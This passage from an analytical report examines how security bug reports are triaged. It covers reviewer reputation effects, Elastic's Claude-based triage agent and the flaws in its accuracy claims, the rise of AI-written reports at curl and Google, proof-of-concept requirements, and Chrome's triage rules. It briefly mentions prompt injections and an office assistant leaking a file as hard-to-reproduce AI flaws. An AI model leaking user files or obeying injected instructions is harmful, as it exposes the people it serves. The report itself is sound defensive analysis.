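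The pairs are weaker evidence than they seem that reviewers give people they trust the benefit of the doubt, though reviewers may well do so. In the researchers' example, two people reported clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a website inside another page to trick visitors into clicking on it. A reporter with a score of 8,342 sent the finding to Palo Alto Software, which fixed it. A reporter with a score of 44 sent a similar one to Kubernetes, an open-source project, whose reviewers replied that no sensitive action was involved. Because the reports concerned different websites, both decisions may have been right.

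A good outcome raises the reporter's score, which could also explain the correlation. Zheng and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. A better test would be to give the same report to several reviewers and hide the reporter's name from half of them.

### Elastic's triage agent

Elastic, which makes search and security software, received over 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, so handling all of them would take about 700 to 1,400 hours. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI agent the company built to do much of this work for about $2 a report.

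The agent, which uses Claude, first assesses who the realistic attacker is, what access they already have and what they would gain. It then scores the severity and recommends what to do. A second review scores the report before receiving the first result, and a person takes over if the conclusions differ. If a test seems worthwhile, the agent follows the reporter's steps on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. A person makes the final decision on every report.

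Reproduction confirms the finding about half the time. When it fails, the reporter has often tested an old version, and in other cases has mistaken intended behaviour for a flaw. Elastic says both that the agent attempts to reproduce about 30% of all reports and that it attempts about 40% of those that pass the analysis. The company also says the analysis rejects roughly 70% of reports, which would make the second figure only 12% of all reports.

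Elastic tested the agent on 764 reports that its staff had already decided, and the agent's decisions matched theirs 85% of the time. This would be the agent's accuracy only if every past decision had been correct. If an engineer wrongly rejected a report of a real flaw, the test marks the agent right for rejecting it too and wrong for recognising the flaw.

A single percentage also doesn't show which mistakes the agent makes. In a sample of 300 reports, it agreed with people 84% of the time, and people had accepted 68% of the reports it accepted. If people had accepted 75 of the 300, these figures would fit an agent that accepted 51 of those 75, rejected the other 24, and accepted 24 that people had rejected. That agent would miss almost a third of the valid reports. A program that rejected every report in the same sample would agree with people 75% of the time. Elastic does not publish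 the counts needed to work out how many valid reports its agent missed.

The developers had also adjusted the agent's rules using the company's whole archive of over 3,300 reports, which presumably includes the 764 test reports. Elastic acknowledges that performance on new reports is what matters and plans to publish those results.

Elastic writes that the remaining 15% of reports go straight to its experts, but nobody knows which reports the agent got wrong until a person has judged them. In testing, the second review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases, but those are not necessarily the reports on which the agent and the staff would disagree.

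Even agreement between staff and the agent on new reports could be misleading, because staff read the agent's analysis before they decide and may follow it. Elastic found that early versions of the agent adopted the reporter's wording without checking it in over 30% of analyses, and the company believes people make the same mistake. To measure accuracy, Elastic could have engineers judge a random sample of reports without seeing the agent's analysis, then test the disputed ones by hand.

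Severity ratings have a similar problem. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight language models, all now old, rate 240 Huntr reports. With the best prompts, the models matched the severity level agreed by the vendor and the reporter 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". The models mostly rated flaws too high, often because they took a report's description of what a flaw could lead to as something the reporter had shown. The researchers also examined four reports that each had two published ratings. For three of these reports the two ratings disagreed, so no model could have matched both.

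### The growth of AI-written reports

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the use of AI in 120,918 bug reports, including reports of ordinary bugs, from 101 open-source projects. The share with signs of AI use rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Reporters don't always mention that they used AI, so the true share is probably higher.

Among reports that had received a verdict from maintainers, those involving AI were about as likely to be valid as others. But maintainers had reached no clear conclusion on 62% of the reports in which AI itself had found the bug. Of the 160 such reports closed within 90 days, 71 had no verdict and no follow-up comments.

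The curl project, maintainer of a widely used program for transferring data, has received both bad and good AI reports. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of its security reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell below 5% before the project stopped paying rewards in early 2026. By April, the share had recovered to about 16%. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), wrote that month in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem.

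Better reports did not reduce the work. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk by Stenberg, says that each report takes hours to days, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the curl project decided that month to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so that more people could help assess them.

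*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's open-source programme stopped accepting product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026 after a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. In 2025, the programme rewarded 62 of 192 reports, according to heise's *Google*, a German news report. Google may have fared worse than curl because it was still paying for reports and curl had stopped. But AI tools were improving at the same time, and the two organisations may also judge validity differently.

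### Should every report need a proof of concept?

GitHub now requires a working proof of concept that shows a concrete security impact, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with programs to reproduce them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts only five of these (11%) as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong. A requirement to show a concrete security impact would probably have excluded most of the 45.

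Evidence from bug reports in general suggests that reproduction helps. Liu and colleagues found that when a reporter had used AI to reproduce a bug, the odds that the report was judged valid were 2.25 times as high, after adjusting for project and report quality. A report with a 50% chance of being judged valid would instead have a 69% chance. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. But maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproduction programs disclosed as AI-written (24%), compared with 5% of the others. With only 34 cases, the true rejection rate for disclosed AI-written programs could be anywhere from about 12% to 40%.

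The researchers also sent maintainers 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, after rerunning each reproduction program and checking that the harness used the software correctly. Maintainers accepted 37 (95% of the reports they decided on), rejected two and had not decided on the rest. The researchers compare their overall acceptance rate of 70% with 26% for their whole dataset, but fuzzing tends to find real bugs. Among decided fuzzing reports in the dataset, 73% were valid, so the improvement for fuzzing reports is from 73% to 95%, which is smaller than the researchers' comparison suggests.

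A strict rule also turns away some valid reports, and this cost grows as reports improve. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, each takes 45 minutes to check, and a demand for a proof of concept removes 80% of the false reports and 20% of the real ones:

| Real flaws among 1,000 reports | Hours saved | Real flaws turned away | Hours saved per flaw turned away |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 578 | 10 | 58 |
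| 160 | 528 | 32 | 17 |

The two rows use curl's success rates of about 5% and 16%. At 16%, the rule saves almost as much time as at 5% but rejects more than three times as many real flaws.

Requiring reporters to reproduce a flaw and demonstrate its impact may exclude serious flaws. A reporter may have seen a prompt injection work once and be unable to repeat it. Demonstrating an overload could disrupt a live service, and proving that one customer can read another's data could require reading a real customer's data, unless the reporter can set up two accounts. Some memory errors are exploitable only in combination with a second flaw that the reporter hasn't found. Bugs that corrupt a model's results have often not received CVEs, and they may not produce any effect that a triager recognises as an attack.

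Accepting every report also delays work on real flaws, because reports of them wait in the same queue as false ones. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, complains that companies now take far longer to act on legitimate reports, and he expects to stop sending his best work to some programmes. Companies can therefore reasonably require a proof of concept before giving a report quick attention, but it is harder to defend ignoring every report that lacks one, especially if the reporter can offer other evidence that the effect occurred.

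### How Chrome's triagers decide

Google's Chrome browser is conventional software, but its guidance for triagers shows how a busy team can apply such a rule. Chromium's *Security Shepherd* describes a rota in which two engineers at a time handle hundreds of reports a week. Before they try to reproduce or fully understand a report, they check whether it includes the right evidence:

| Claim | Evidence the reporter must attach |
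|---|---|
| Code execution | A proof of concept |
| Crash detected by AddressSanitizer | A stack trace with readable function names |
| Crash in the JavaScript engine | The JavaScript file that causes it |
| Misleading display, such as a false web address | A short video |

If the evidence is missing, the engineers close the report and explain what it lacks. The reporter can then open a new one. They don't accept strange output or a crash in a unit test as evidence, and they usually don't accept a crash in a modified copy of the browser. One exception is a copy with a modified renderer, the part of Chrome that displays web pages, because the rest of the browser is supposed to withstand a renderer that an attacker has taken over.

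Chrome engineers who are in doubt about a report should lean towards closing it. They look first at reports from companies' security teams, reports from people who have sent valid ones before, and reports of flaws that would be severe if real. Chrome openly uses reputation to help order the queue, which is sensible because past success is some evidence of future success. But a newcomer who reports a real flaw unclearly is more likely to wait or to have the report closed.

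Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* gives advice on reports that seem to come from a language model. Warning signs include references to unrelated CVEs or nonexistent functions, and long accounts of the impact without an exploit. Chrome's engineers don't treat these signs as proof, and they don't reject a report just because it used AI. They skip the prose, look for the code and read the proof of concept before running it. They analyze a report in detail only if it has a simple proof of concept that looks workable or a stack trace that looks valid.

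A stack trace records a single occurrence of a crash, so accepting stack traces allows people to report crashes that happen only occasionally. A company that runs a language model could similarly ask for the time and identifier of the conversation and check its own logs. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google was looking for ways to collect such details without harming users' privacy.

Another version of Chromium's guidance covers reports that may describe a real bug but lack evidence that an attacker could reach or exploit it. Triagers can pass these reports to the engineers responsible for the code if they clearly mark them as speculative. Under similar rules, if a reporter had a server log of the office assistant leaking a file once but could not repeat the leak, a triager could still send the report to the engineers, marked as speculative.
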